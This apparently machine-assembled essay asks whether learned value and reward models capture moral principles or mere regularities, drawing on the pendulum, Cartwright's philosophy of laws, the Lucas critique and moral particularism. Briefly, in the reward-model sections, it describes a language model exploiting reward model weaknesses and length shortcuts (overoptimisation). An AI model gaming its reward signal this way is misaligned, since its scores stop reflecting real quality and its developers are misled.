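# Do learned value models capture principles or only regularities in human judgments?

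## What is a learned value model, and what would it mean for it to hold a principle?

A value model is a machine-learning system that predicts or scores what people judge good, right or preferable. Developers build one by collecting human judgments, such as ratings of described actions or choices between two chatbot answers, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs agree with them. The best-known kind is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of AI outputs and produces scores that developers use to train an AI system or select among its outputs. OpenAI used reward models to train InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT, and they have been a regular part of language-model training since then.

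A value model could come to match human judgments closely in at least two ways. It may have learned a principle, a compact rule that accounts for many judgments and still gives the right answer when circumstances change. Or it may have fitted a phenomenological regularity, a pattern that describes the observed cases accurately without capturing what produces them. The two can agree on every case anyone has checked and still differ on the next one. This matters in practice because developers apply value models mostly to cases that no human has judged.

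Value models differ from the "value functions" of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a value function estimates how much reward a system can still expect from its present state, whatever that reward measures.

### How human judgments become training data

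Ratings are the simplest judgments to collect. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 people in the United States to rate actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree averaged 3.05, and copying a classmate's answer sheet in an exam averaged −2.24.

Moral verdicts can be given in words or as a plain yes or no. The standard example of a model trained on them is Delphi, described by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save your child as okay. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it learned from 1.75 million judgments, most of them by educated crowd workers in the United States. Other researchers take verdicts from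 the internet. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where commenters judge whether the poster behaved acceptably and explain why. Its dataset also records how much the commenters agreed, from 0.5 for an even split to 1.0 for unanimity.

Reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

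Developers often turn other kinds of judgment into such pairs. Lambert notes that if a rater gives one answer 5 out of 5 and another 2, developers usually record only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A ranking yields many pairs at once. Raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons.

The PRISM label records which answer won but not why. The winning answer was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite. The rater could have chosen it for any of these qualities, and a model that learns to reward any one of them will rank this pair correctly.

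### Fitting a reward model

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small component that outputs a single number, the score. This component takes as input the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers.

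To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Bradley and Terry assumed that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If r(A) and r(B) are scores, defined as the logarithms of those strengths, the formula becomes:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

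The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other.

Suppose, with invented scores, that a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and e^−1.5 is about 0.22, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the penalty is about 0.20. Had the rater chosen "Jacob Zuma", the penalty would have been about 1.70, and training would have adjusted the scores much more, pushing them towards each other. Fitting a reward model means repeating this over many thousands of pairs to find the parameters with the lowest average penalty.

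Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same 82%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score doesn't measure how good an answer is. The formula also doesn't include the reasons for the choices, so it rewards any arithmetic on the 4,096 numbers that reproduces the choices.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of a reward model's score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several answers to one prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score; Malik and colleagues generated 16 per prompt in their tests. Developers also use the score to filter training data. In reinforcement learning, developers normally add a penalty for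 drifting too far from the original language model. Liu and colleagues explain that the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving its answers. Pushing a score so high that further gains lower true quality is called overoptimisation.

### The pendulum

Kepler described a regularity in the planets' orbits, and Newton's law of gravitation gave the principle behind it. This is the standard historical example, but a pendulum shows the same contrast with easier arithmetic.

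Galileo, watching a chandelier, concluded that a pendulum takes the same time to swing back and forth however wide the swing. For small swings this is very nearly true. The period, the time for one full swing, is close to 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity, and the width of the swing does not appear in the formula. At 10 degrees from the vertical the true period is about 0.2% longer than the formula gives. At 90 degrees it is 18% longer: Graber-Mitchell (2018), in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum*, computes 2.36 seconds for a pendulum whose period by the rule would be 2. (Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the same gap at 15.3%, because they divide by the true period.)

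The equation of motion, which follows from Newton's laws, covers both swings:

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, and the left side is the rate at which the swing speeds up or slows down. Gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to the sine of the angle. Galileo's rule would hold exactly if the pull were proportional to the angle itself. At 10 degrees the sine and the angle (in radians) differ by half a percent, so the rule works. At 90 degrees the pull is 36% weaker than it would be if it were proportional to the angle, so the weight returns more slowly and the period grows. The equation therefore explains why the rule works for small swings and fails for wide ones, and anyone who has it can work out in advance where the rule will fail. The equation is also limited, because it leaves out air resistance, which distorted some older measurements of swings wider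 than 35 degrees.

Suppose someone times a few hundred pendulum swings, none wider than 7 degrees, with an ordinary stopwatch. Lima and Arun put the typical error of such timing at 0.1%, and Galileo's rule is off by less than that below 7 degrees. If the experimenter fits a model to most of the swings and checks it on the rest, both Galileo's rule and the equation of motion pass. To separate them, the experimenter needs much more precise timing or a wider swing.

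### The parallel claim about values

For a value model to hold a principle, a compact rule must account for the judgments in its training data, and the model's scores must keep following that rule when circumstances change in ways the data did not cover.

Researchers usually test a value model by setting aside part of the data, fitting the model on the rest, and counting how often it predicts the held-out judgments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists this accuracy as one proper test of a reward model, along with calibration (whether choices predicted at 80% come true about 80% of the time) and behaviour in actual use. A model that had merely stored its training examples would not predict held-out judgments accurately. But the held-out cases share their raters, sources and style with the training cases. Reward models can learn shortcuts,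 which *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) defines as features that correlate with human preference without causing it. If raters in a dataset mostly chose the longer answer because longer answers there tended to be more informative, a model that rewards length will do well on the held-out pairs too.

More precise measurement helps less here than it does with a pendulum, because raters disagree with one another, and their disagreement can easily hide a small systematic difference between a shortcut and a principle. The practical way to tell the two apart is to test the model on different kinds of cases.

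Schröder and colleagues did this with 30 short moral scenarios. On the original wordings, four language models' ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers then changed the scenarios' meaning by altering a word or two. On average, people rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and "to shave him" at 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave −3.9 and −3.82. People rated a campaign to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners at 2.6 and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35, while the model gave 3.86 and 3.81. Across the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

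Part of that fall comes from where the scenarios sat on the rating scale. People judged every original scenario clearly good or clearly bad, so a model that only sorted them into those two groups would correlate strongly with the human averages. Most reworded scenarios landed near the middle of the scale, where a high correlation is harder to get. The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones. The beard and prisoner examples still show that the original wordings could not distinguish a model that tracked humiliation and injustice from one that tracked the words that usually accompany them.

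A model's training range is the kinds of cases in its training data, such as pendulum swings of up to 7 degrees or the everyday situations that Delphi's mostly American raters judged. Extrapolation means applying the model to cases outside that range. Distribution shift is broader and covers any difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it is used on. If a pendulum model is fitted mainly to 2-degree swings, with some as large as 7 degrees, and then used mainly on 6-degree swings, the distribution has shifted but the swings are still within the training range. Using the model on 90-degree swings would be extrapolation.

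Shifts can be ordinary. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model was significantly less useful in reinforcement learning when its training prompts came from a different collection than the prompts used there, even if it had scored well on their benchmark. Reinforcement learning itself also causes a shift, because it changes the answers the reward model has to score. These shifts are harder to measure in text than with a pendulum, where the angle shows how far a case lies outside the range. "Shame" and "shave", for example, differ by only one letter but have unrelated meanings.

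### Existence, representation and use

Whether a value model has learned principles is really three questions, and evidence on one of them can leave the others open.

The question of existence is whether human judgments follow principles that a model could learn. The pendulum had an equation to find, but moral judgments and preferences may have no counterpart, or different groups of people may have different ones. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists reasons for doubt: preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how a question is framed, and can be circular. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent circular preferences, because if people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, A's score would have to be higher than itself. Inconsistent data don't rule out a principle, since stopwatch readings also vary even though the pendulum follows an equation. Checking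 predictions is a greater difficulty. A stopwatch can test a prediction about a 90-degree swing, but the only available check for an unfamiliar moral case may be more human judgment, which may also be unsteady there.

Representation concerns the inside of the network. If a principle exists, the numbers that a reward model computes for an answer might encode that principle, or only features that usually accompany it. The model could be highly accurate in either case.

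A network could represent a principle without using it. For example, it could encode whether an answer is true and still compute its score mainly from the answer's length. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a possible case, in which a language model predicted human judgments about when it is acceptable to break a rule. Its predictions were better when the researchers had it reason in steps than when they simply asked for the answer. According to the book, this suggests that the model had a structure it did not at first use on its own. But the instruction to reason in steps may also have supplied some of that structure, in which case the improvement is weaker evidence of what the network already represented.

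## What separates a phenomenological law from a principle?

Scientists commonly distinguish two kinds of law. Fundamental laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation or the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, are few and abstract, and supposedly hold everywhere. Phenomenological laws describe how particular kinds of system behave. Examples are Ohm's law for electric current and Fick's law, which relates how fast a substance spreads through a mixture to how steeply its concentration changes from place to place. On the traditional view, phenomenological laws are second best, useful until someone derives them from the fundamental laws.

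In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright reversed this ranking. She argued that phenomenological laws can be true of the situations they describe, whereas fundamental laws explain a great deal but are false of almost any real situation, because several causes nearly always act together. She accepted that electrons exist but doubted that the fundamental equations are true.

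### Gravity and electricity at once

Cartwright's essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, a chapter of the book, starts from the law of gravitation. Two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Coulomb's law, for the electric force between two charges, has the same form, with charges in place of masses and a different constant. An electron and a proton have both mass and charge. At any distance, the electric attraction between them is more than 10³⁹ times the gravitational one. If the law of gravitation states the force between any two bodies, it is wildly wrong about the inside of an atom.

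The law can be amended to hold only if no other forces are at work. Philosophers call this condition a ceteris paribus clause, from the Latin for "other things being equal". Cartwright accepts that the amended law is true, but it no longer applies to the electron and proton, or to any other case where gravity acts alongside other forces, and explaining such cases was one of the main reasons for wanting the law. Cartwright writes that "the cost of explanatory power is descriptive adequacy", a line Spurrett quotes in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*. To explain a mixed case, a law must keep the same form whether its cause acts alone or with others, but to be true of that case, it would have to give the effect that actually occurs, which differs from the effect of the cause acting alone.

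Physics students learn another answer, that forces add. Gravity produces one force and electricity another, each exactly as its law requires, and the total is their sum. Cartwright replies that only the total force is real and that the components exist only in the calculation. She admits that intuitions divide on this, and offers a case where the components are harder to believe in. Physicists work out the lowest energy levels of the carbon atom in stages. Averaging the electric repulsion between electrons gives one level, and treating the repulsion more exactly gives three. Including the electrons' spin then splits the lowest of these into three, for a total of five. Carbon atoms have these five levels but not the level that was split, even though that level is an essential step in the explanation.

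The philosopher Lewis Creary proposed an account that keeps both kinds of truth, in which some laws give the influences at work and others give what results when influences combine. Cartwright thinks this describes mechanics well, because mechanics has a general rule for combining forces. Most of science has no such rule. For example, when a liquid's temperature is uneven, the temperature differences also drive a flow, and Fick's law gives the wrong answer until someone adds a term for this effect. Engineers have that term, but they have no general method for finding the right term for every other combination of causes.

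Fick's law is itself phenomenological, so phenomenological laws also fail when a second cause is present. Cartwright counts such a law as true only once it includes whatever correction the particular mixture needs. In her view, people describe nature best with a vast number of these corrected laws, each made to fit its own situation.

Cartwright later put the point less starkly in *The Dethronement of Laws in Science*. There she allows that the laws of physics can be true, but only where physicists can describe every relevant cause in the strict vocabulary of physics. Her example is Gravity Probe, a Stanford experiment that put four gyroscopes in space to test a prediction of general relativity. The team spent over twenty years trying to exclude every other cause that might turn the gyroscopes. She considers it speculation to say that the law also holds in places that nobody has arranged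 so carefully.

### How far the replies succeed

Carl Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the belief that some mathematical laws hold everywhere. Much of the dispute concerns a banknote fluttering down in a public square, an example Cartwright took from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, should govern the fall, but no one can write down the forces the wind exerts on a floppy piece of paper. Cartwright concludes that nobody has good grounds for applying the law there. Hoefer objects that on this standard a law holds only where someone has shown it to hold, which amounts to refusing to generalise at all. The matter in the square is the same as the matter in a laboratory, so the simplest hypothesis is that it obeys the same laws.

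In her response alongside Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright says that a hydrogen atom in the square is under different influences from one in a laboratory. The law applies in the square only if its equation can represent all of those influences, which is a further assumption.

Hoefer's best evidence is the hydrogen atom. Physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly for one proton and one electron, and the solution gives a stable atom whose energy levels match the light that hydrogen emits. Someone who knew only that opposite charges attract would expect the two particles to collide, so the equation does more than summarise familiar tendencies. But for an isolated hydrogen atom, the equation already includes everything relevant, so the example does not answer the argument about mixed causes. Hoefer also concedes, in a note, that Cartwright's view would be more accurate if physics were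 never to improve on its present theories. Hoefer makes it reasonable to believe that universal laws exist, but does not show that anyone has yet written one down.

Surface disorder is weak evidence against underlying laws. Spurrett points to Conway's Game of Life, a computer grid whose cells switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Enthusiasts can argue over whether a moving pattern is a "spaceship" or a "puffer train" even though the rules are not in doubt. Similarly, messy human judgments could still come from simple principles.

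Nugayev (1992), in *How the Laws of Physics Can Be Confronted with Experience*, argues that fundamental laws do more than summarise the known phenomenological ones, because physicists successfully use them to predict the results of experiments that nobody has performed. On Nugayev's account, an experiment can directly refute only a model that physicists derive from a fundamental law, such as a model of an oscillator. Physicists have reason to question the law itself when it and another fundamental law give contradictory results about the same object. Einstein, for instance, arrived at general relativity by reconciling Newton's theory of gravity with special relativity.

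The argument from prediction succeeds against the idea that all the content of physics lies in its phenomenological laws. It is weaker against the claim that fundamental laws are false, because Cartwright had already granted that they have great predictive power. A law can lead physicists to a correct new prediction and still, taken alone, give the wrong force between an electron and a proton. The dispute continues, and *Laws of Physics* (Chen 2024) defends the view that simple fundamental laws govern the world.

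### Degrees of stability and invariance

Sandra Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, rejects the two-way division. She argues that every law of nature depends on conditions that could have been otherwise, and that laws differ in how stable those conditions are across space and time. The conservation of mass-energy depends on features of the universe that hardly vary. The claim that all the coins in Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper, a stock example from philosophy, is at the other extreme, because anyone could make it false by adding a quarter. Mendel's law of segregation, that half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one copy of a gene and half carry the other, lies between them. It depends on an evolutionary history that might have gone differently, and some genes are exceptions that get into more than half of the eggs or sperm.

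Mitchell concludes that the less stable the conditions behind a generalisation, the more its user must know about where it has held before applying it somewhere new. She accepts many of Cartwright's criticisms but not the strict idea of a law that they assume. She is willing to call Mendel's rule a law because biologists can use it to predict and explain.

James Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argues that whether a relationship can explain something depends on whether it is invariant under intervention, not on how widely it holds. An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only by way of X. The relationship between X and Y can explain Y if and only if it survives at least some such changes. For example, a falling barometer goes with an approaching storm in every country, but low air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down does not bring rain, so the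 barometer reading does not explain the storm.

The length shortcut in reward models fails the same test. Padding an answer with filler intervenes on its length, but raters won't like the answer more if they valued the information. A reward model that scores length has learned a correlation, like the one between the barometer and the storm.

Above Woodward's threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Under Hooke's law, the pull of a spring is proportional to its stretch. This relation holds under many changes to the stretch but fails when someone pulls the spring too far. Even a rough statistical fit can pass the threshold, such as Hitchcock and Woodward's example of an equation that predicts a plant's height from the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation is nothing like a law of nature, but it explains something if changing the water changes the height by about the predicted amount.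 The generalisation about Goodman's coins falls below the threshold because putting a coin in the pocket does not turn it into copper.

Marc Lange, in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, holds that a law's invariance differs from an accident's in kind rather than in degree. For value models, it is more useful to treat invariance as a matter of degree, because a model can be reliable under some changes and not others without capturing anything as strict as a law.

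### What happens when policy relies on a regularity

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied a similar line of thought to the statistical models that economists were using to compare government policies. Those models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, e for random shocks, and θ for numbers that economists estimate from past data. To judge a new policy, they changed x and kept θ. Lucas objected that θ reflects how people decide to spend, invest and set prices, and that these decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes the expectations, and θ changes with them.

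Household spending is Lucas's simplest example. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, roughly what they expect to receive over the long run, and disregard temporary ups and downs. An economist who sees only current income and fits a straight line to spending will get the slope

k × Var(permanent) / [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

where Var measures how much each part of income varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.9 and that the permanent part accounts for two thirds of the variation. The slope is then 0.6, and the line forecasts well as long as income keeps varying in the same way. Now the government sends every household a single payment of $100. The line predicts $60 of extra spending. According to the theory, people who know that the payment will not recur spend almost none of it. If the government instead raised incomes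 by $100 a year for good, they would spend $90 more a year.

Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts are not evidence that a model can evaluate policy. The best-known example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and the leading models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by permanently raising inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the relation shifts.

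Testing a value model's held-out accuracy is like testing these models on short-term forecasts. Using a reward model's score as a training target is closer to a policy change, since it changes how the answers are produced. The comparison isn't exact, because in Lucas's examples people change their behaviour, whereas raters may go on judging as before while the language model changes what it writes. In both cases, though, the regularity depended on the process that produced the original data, and that process has changed.

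Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions that produce the regularity, but even those may not be fixed. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman notes that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon had shown that Lucas's own criticism applies to the strategy of Lucas and Thomas Sargent, and he proposes modelling the government's choices as well.

### Four marks of a principle

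People who say that a model has learned a principle may have any of several properties in mind. One is compression, meaning that a short rule accounts for many cases. Some philosophers base their whole account of laws on compression. In the "systems approach" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes, the laws belong to whichever true theory best balances simplicity and strength. Mitchell is interested in a second property, range, which is the variety of conditions in which the rule holds. Woodward requires a third, support for counterfactuals: the rule must correctly predict what would happen if someone changed one of the things it relates. For a value model, this means that when one detail of a case changes and the rest stays the same, the score should change as people's judgment does.

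The remaining mark is reuse on new questions. A rule has it if people can combine the rule with other knowledge to answer questions of a kind that the original data did not contain. Hooke's law shows how this works. Suppose that a one-kilogram weight stretches a spring by 10 centimetres. The spring's stiffness k, the force per metre of stretch, is then 98 newtons per metre. Putting Hooke's force into Newton's second law, a derivation that Nugayev also uses, gives

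m d²x/dt² = −kx

where m is the mass and x its distance from the resting position. The solutions of this equation swing back and forth with a period of 2π√(m/k), which here is 0.63 seconds. The only measurement was a length, and it has answered a question about time.

A regularity can have some of these marks and lack others. Every region of space contains faint radiation at a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. One number describes the whole universe, so this regularity has about as much compression and range as possible. Woodward points out that it still fails his test. Altering the radiation in one region would not alter it elsewhere, because the radiation everywhere is an effect of the same conditions in the early universe. Hooke's law passes the test despite its narrow range. Many springs do not obey it, and the rest obey it only up to a limit, but within that limit it correctly predicts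 what would happen if someone pulled harder.

A value model might agree with people on thousands of topics and still miss the effect of changing one detail. GPT-4o-mini missed such an effect when the purpose of cutting an elder's beard changed from shaming him to shaving him. Testing a model on more topics would show how widely it agrees with people, but might not reveal this fault.

### Is a model of regularities the inferior kind?

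On Cartwright's view, a collection of well-fitted regularities may be more accurate than a compact rule within the conditions that the data cover. A value model might hold two principles, that killing animals is wrong and that protecting one's child is right. Each alone would give the wrong verdict on some cases where both matter, just as the law of gravitation alone gives the wrong force inside an atom. To handle Delphi's example of killing a bear to save your child, the model would also need a way to combine the two principles. Mechanics combines forces by vector addition, but ethics has no agreed equivalent, so a model could learn sound principles and still misjudge cases that involve more than one of them.

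There may also be no compact rule to find. If moral particularists are right that human values don't reduce to general principles, a model made of many local regularities would represent those values more faithfully than one that compressed them into a few principles.

Regularities are still not safe to extrapolate. In the reply to Hoefer, Cartwright says that, as a good rule of thumb, smaller inductions are better supported than larger ones. A phenomenological law is reliable only where someone has fitted and checked it, and developers mostly use value models outside that range. An engineer who meets an unfamiliar mixture can measure it and add a correction to Fick's law. A reward model scores an unfamiliar answer as it would any other, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the regularities behind it still hold.

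## Do human moral judgments follow principles that could be learned?

Generalists in moral philosophy hold that moral thought depends on principles, such as a duty to keep promises or a command to maximise happiness. Particularists deny this. If the most radical particularists are right, there are no principles behind people's judgments for a value model to learn, however much data it is trained on.

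The dispute depends partly on what a moral principle is. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, distinguishes two conceptions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. As an absolute principle, "don't break promises" means that breaking a promise is always wrong overall. As a contributory principle, it means that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though something else may count for more.

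If a moral theory has more than one absolute principle, the principles can conflict. If one forbids all lies and another requires people to save lives whenever they can, a case where only a lie would save a life shows that at least one of the principles is false. The theory then can't explain how there could be genuine moral reasons both for and against the lie. Classical utilitarianism avoids this conflict by having only one principle, but it implies that only happiness matters.

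In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a contributory theory. He listed what he called prima facie duties, among them keeping promises, showing gratitude, being just and not causing harm. Each duty always counts, but Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person should do overall. A value model that had learned Ross's duties would still need a way to combine them, as in Delphi's bear example.

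### Reasons that change sides

Dancy thinks that even Ross's duties are too regular. His main argument is the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature may count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. His first example comes from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the red appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue, and is no longer even an outweighed reason to believe it is red.

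The force of a moral reason also seems to depend on context. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that gives nobody a reason to do it. A value model that had learned that being considerate always makes an act better would misjudge this case.

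One generalist response is to build the exceptions into the principle. For example, a promise gives you a reason to act unless what you promised is immoral, or someone forced you to make the promise, and so on until nobody can think of another counterexample. Dancy objects that the absence of force only enables the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. Hooker doubts that ethics needs this distinction, and argues that it would not establish particularism anyway. The distinction may matter to a philosopher who wants to know what makes an act right, but it matters much less for a learner, because a rule that includes the conditions gives the same verdicts whichever parts of it are reasons. The rule is difficult to learn because the list of conditions gets long.

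The main reply to Dancy is that holism leaves room for principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Sean McKeever, Michael Ridge and Pekka Väyrynen point out that whether a fact counts for or against an act could vary in a regular way that someone could write down. Kant arguably thought that the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what moral properties are. If being good just is being a pleasure without malice, for example, the principle connecting them would not be an accident.

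The reply succeeds as a point of logic, because Dancy's examples count only against simple principles. But they leave open how complicated the principles would have to be, and a value model can hold a principle, in the sense of a compact rule, only if they are not very complicated. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect, so the non-moral facts of a case always fix its moral status. Both sides deny that this alone gives them principles, since a full statement of how the non-moral facts fix moral status might be an enormous list of cases, full of irrelevant detail. A large network could reproduce part of that list without having found anything shorter.

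McKeever and Ridge also argue that people with good moral judgment could hardly cope with new situations, as they do, unless a limited number of considerations mattered and a limited number of conditions determined whether each one counts. Critics reply that this overestimates human ability, and that moral skill may be broad and still fail in utterly novel circumstances. In that case, people's moral judgment, like a learned model's, would be reliable only within something like the range of situations it was trained on.

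Particularists also deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Berker (2007) argues that this denial, together with holism, leaves them without a coherent idea of what a reason is. It is hard to say what "counting in favour" means if a consideration makes no regular contribution and no finite formula combines the contributions.

### Rules that people follow without knowing them

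People can follow rules they can't state. English speakers notice at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, though most couldn't give the rule it breaks. The legal scholar John Mikhail, among others, thinks moral judgment works similarly, an idea that goes back to John Rawls and borrows from Noam Chomsky's linguistics.

Trolley cases are the usual illustration. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people say that diverting it is permissible. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it, and most people say that this is wrong. Few people can justify the difference. On the moral grammar view, it comes from an unstated rule, plausibly one that treats harm intended as a means more severely than harm that is merely foreseen. Such a rule would separate the two cases because the large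 man's body stops the trolley, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

In the psychologist Marc Hauser's version of the theory, every child starts with the same abstract principles, but the local culture sets their parameters, so a large but finite number of moral systems is possible. If so, value models would have compact rules to find, though data from one culture might reveal only that culture's parameters. Kürthy (2019), in *“Ought Implies Can” as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, defends the analogy with language as the most productive framework for studying moral thought.

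The rival view is that trolley intuitions come from heuristics, which are quick responses to cues that usually accompany what matters morally. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) explain judgments about harm by two systems, one driven more by emotion and the other by deliberate reasoning. Pushing a man to his death provokes a strong aversion that flipping a switch does not, while counting lives favours saving the five in both cases.

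Some of the evidence fits heuristics better than a bare rule about means. People approve less of killing one person to save many when the killing is physically direct, and more when the killing also saves their own life. Neither change affects whether the victim serves as a means. A defender of moral grammar can add rules to cover these effects, but each added rule makes the grammar less compact. People also approve more of the killing when the victim would have died anyway, but this favours neither side because it could reflect a sensible principle about how much harm the act does.

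### Guarini's networks

Critics challenged particularists to explain how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how, since they generalise from old cases to new ones without anyone having to write a moral rule into them. The essay *Rules* similarly warns that a fixation on rules may misrepresent what goes on inside successful moral agents.

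To test Dancy's suggestion, the philosopher Marcello Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a small network to sort acts into permissible and impermissible without giving it any moral principles. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the set-up, which used 22 training cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which Guarini labelled permissible. In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he labelled impermissible. The trained network classified 38 further cases fairly well, but its performance depended on the choice of training cases. Unless Jack and Jill performed exactly the same acts in training, the network could become biased against men or women.

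Guarini found reclassification, in which people change their verdict on one case by comparing it with another, harder than classification. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) uses Judith Thomson's story of someone who wakes up connected to a famous violinist who will die if disconnected. Some people who think abortion after rape is wrong, but that walking away from the violinist is permissible, come to see the two cases as alike and change their minds about abortion. This requires considering which similarities and differences matter. The 2006 network could not do this, and Wallach reports that it could neither derive a principle nor give a reason for its verdicts. Guarini concluded that particularism may contain real insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of principle.

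In a later simulation, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases, combining two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network processed each case one phrase at a time, building up a representation of it in 24 internal numbers. Guarini then tested some features separately. Although the training cases always included a motive or a consequence, the network output "impermissible" when he entered only "Jill kills Jack". When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and added that someone gained freedom from an imposed burden, it output "permissible". The two features seemed to push the verdict in opposite directions.

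The network's internal numbers showed the same pattern. Along the direction in which cases varied most, killing, revenge and the suffering of innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it back. Guarini describes these as weak contributory standards, meaning that each feature always pushes in the same direction, but with varying strength. Something like Ross's duties described what the network had learned, although nobody had given it any principles.

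One case shows how the strengths could vary. Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months. The network classified this as impermissible, as it was trained to, but its internal representation of the case was closer to those of permissible cases. According to Guarini, freedom from the burden outweighed killing at the internal stage, but the reverse was true at the output. Someone looking only at the internal representation would therefore have predicted the wrong verdict.

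These results count against the idea that a network trained on cases cannot contain anything resembling principles. They are much weaker evidence about human morality, because Guarini chose both the features and the labels, and the labels were orderly. For example, all 33 test cases in which someone killed to escape a burden were labeled impermissible, and all 33 in which someone allowed a death for that purpose were labeled permissible. One would expect a network trained on such data to be orderly too. His argument about the internal numbers is also against the view that features contribute only as indivisible wholes, which is more extreme than Dancy's holism.

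Delphi learned from a far larger and messier set of judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that it generalised well to new situations. The situations it covers include the kind of reversal that interests Dancy. For example, helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not. A network could get both cases right by learning a principle with its exceptions, or by learning many local patterns.

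### Moral theory as curve fitting

A philosopher who checks a moral theory against intuitions about cases is doing something like fitting a curve to data. Each intuition is a data point that may be mistaken, and a theory overfits if it matches the errors in the data as well as the pattern. Nick Beckstead discusses noisy intuitions of this kind in his 2013 thesis, and Timothy Williamson discusses overfitting in philosophy in his 2024 book.

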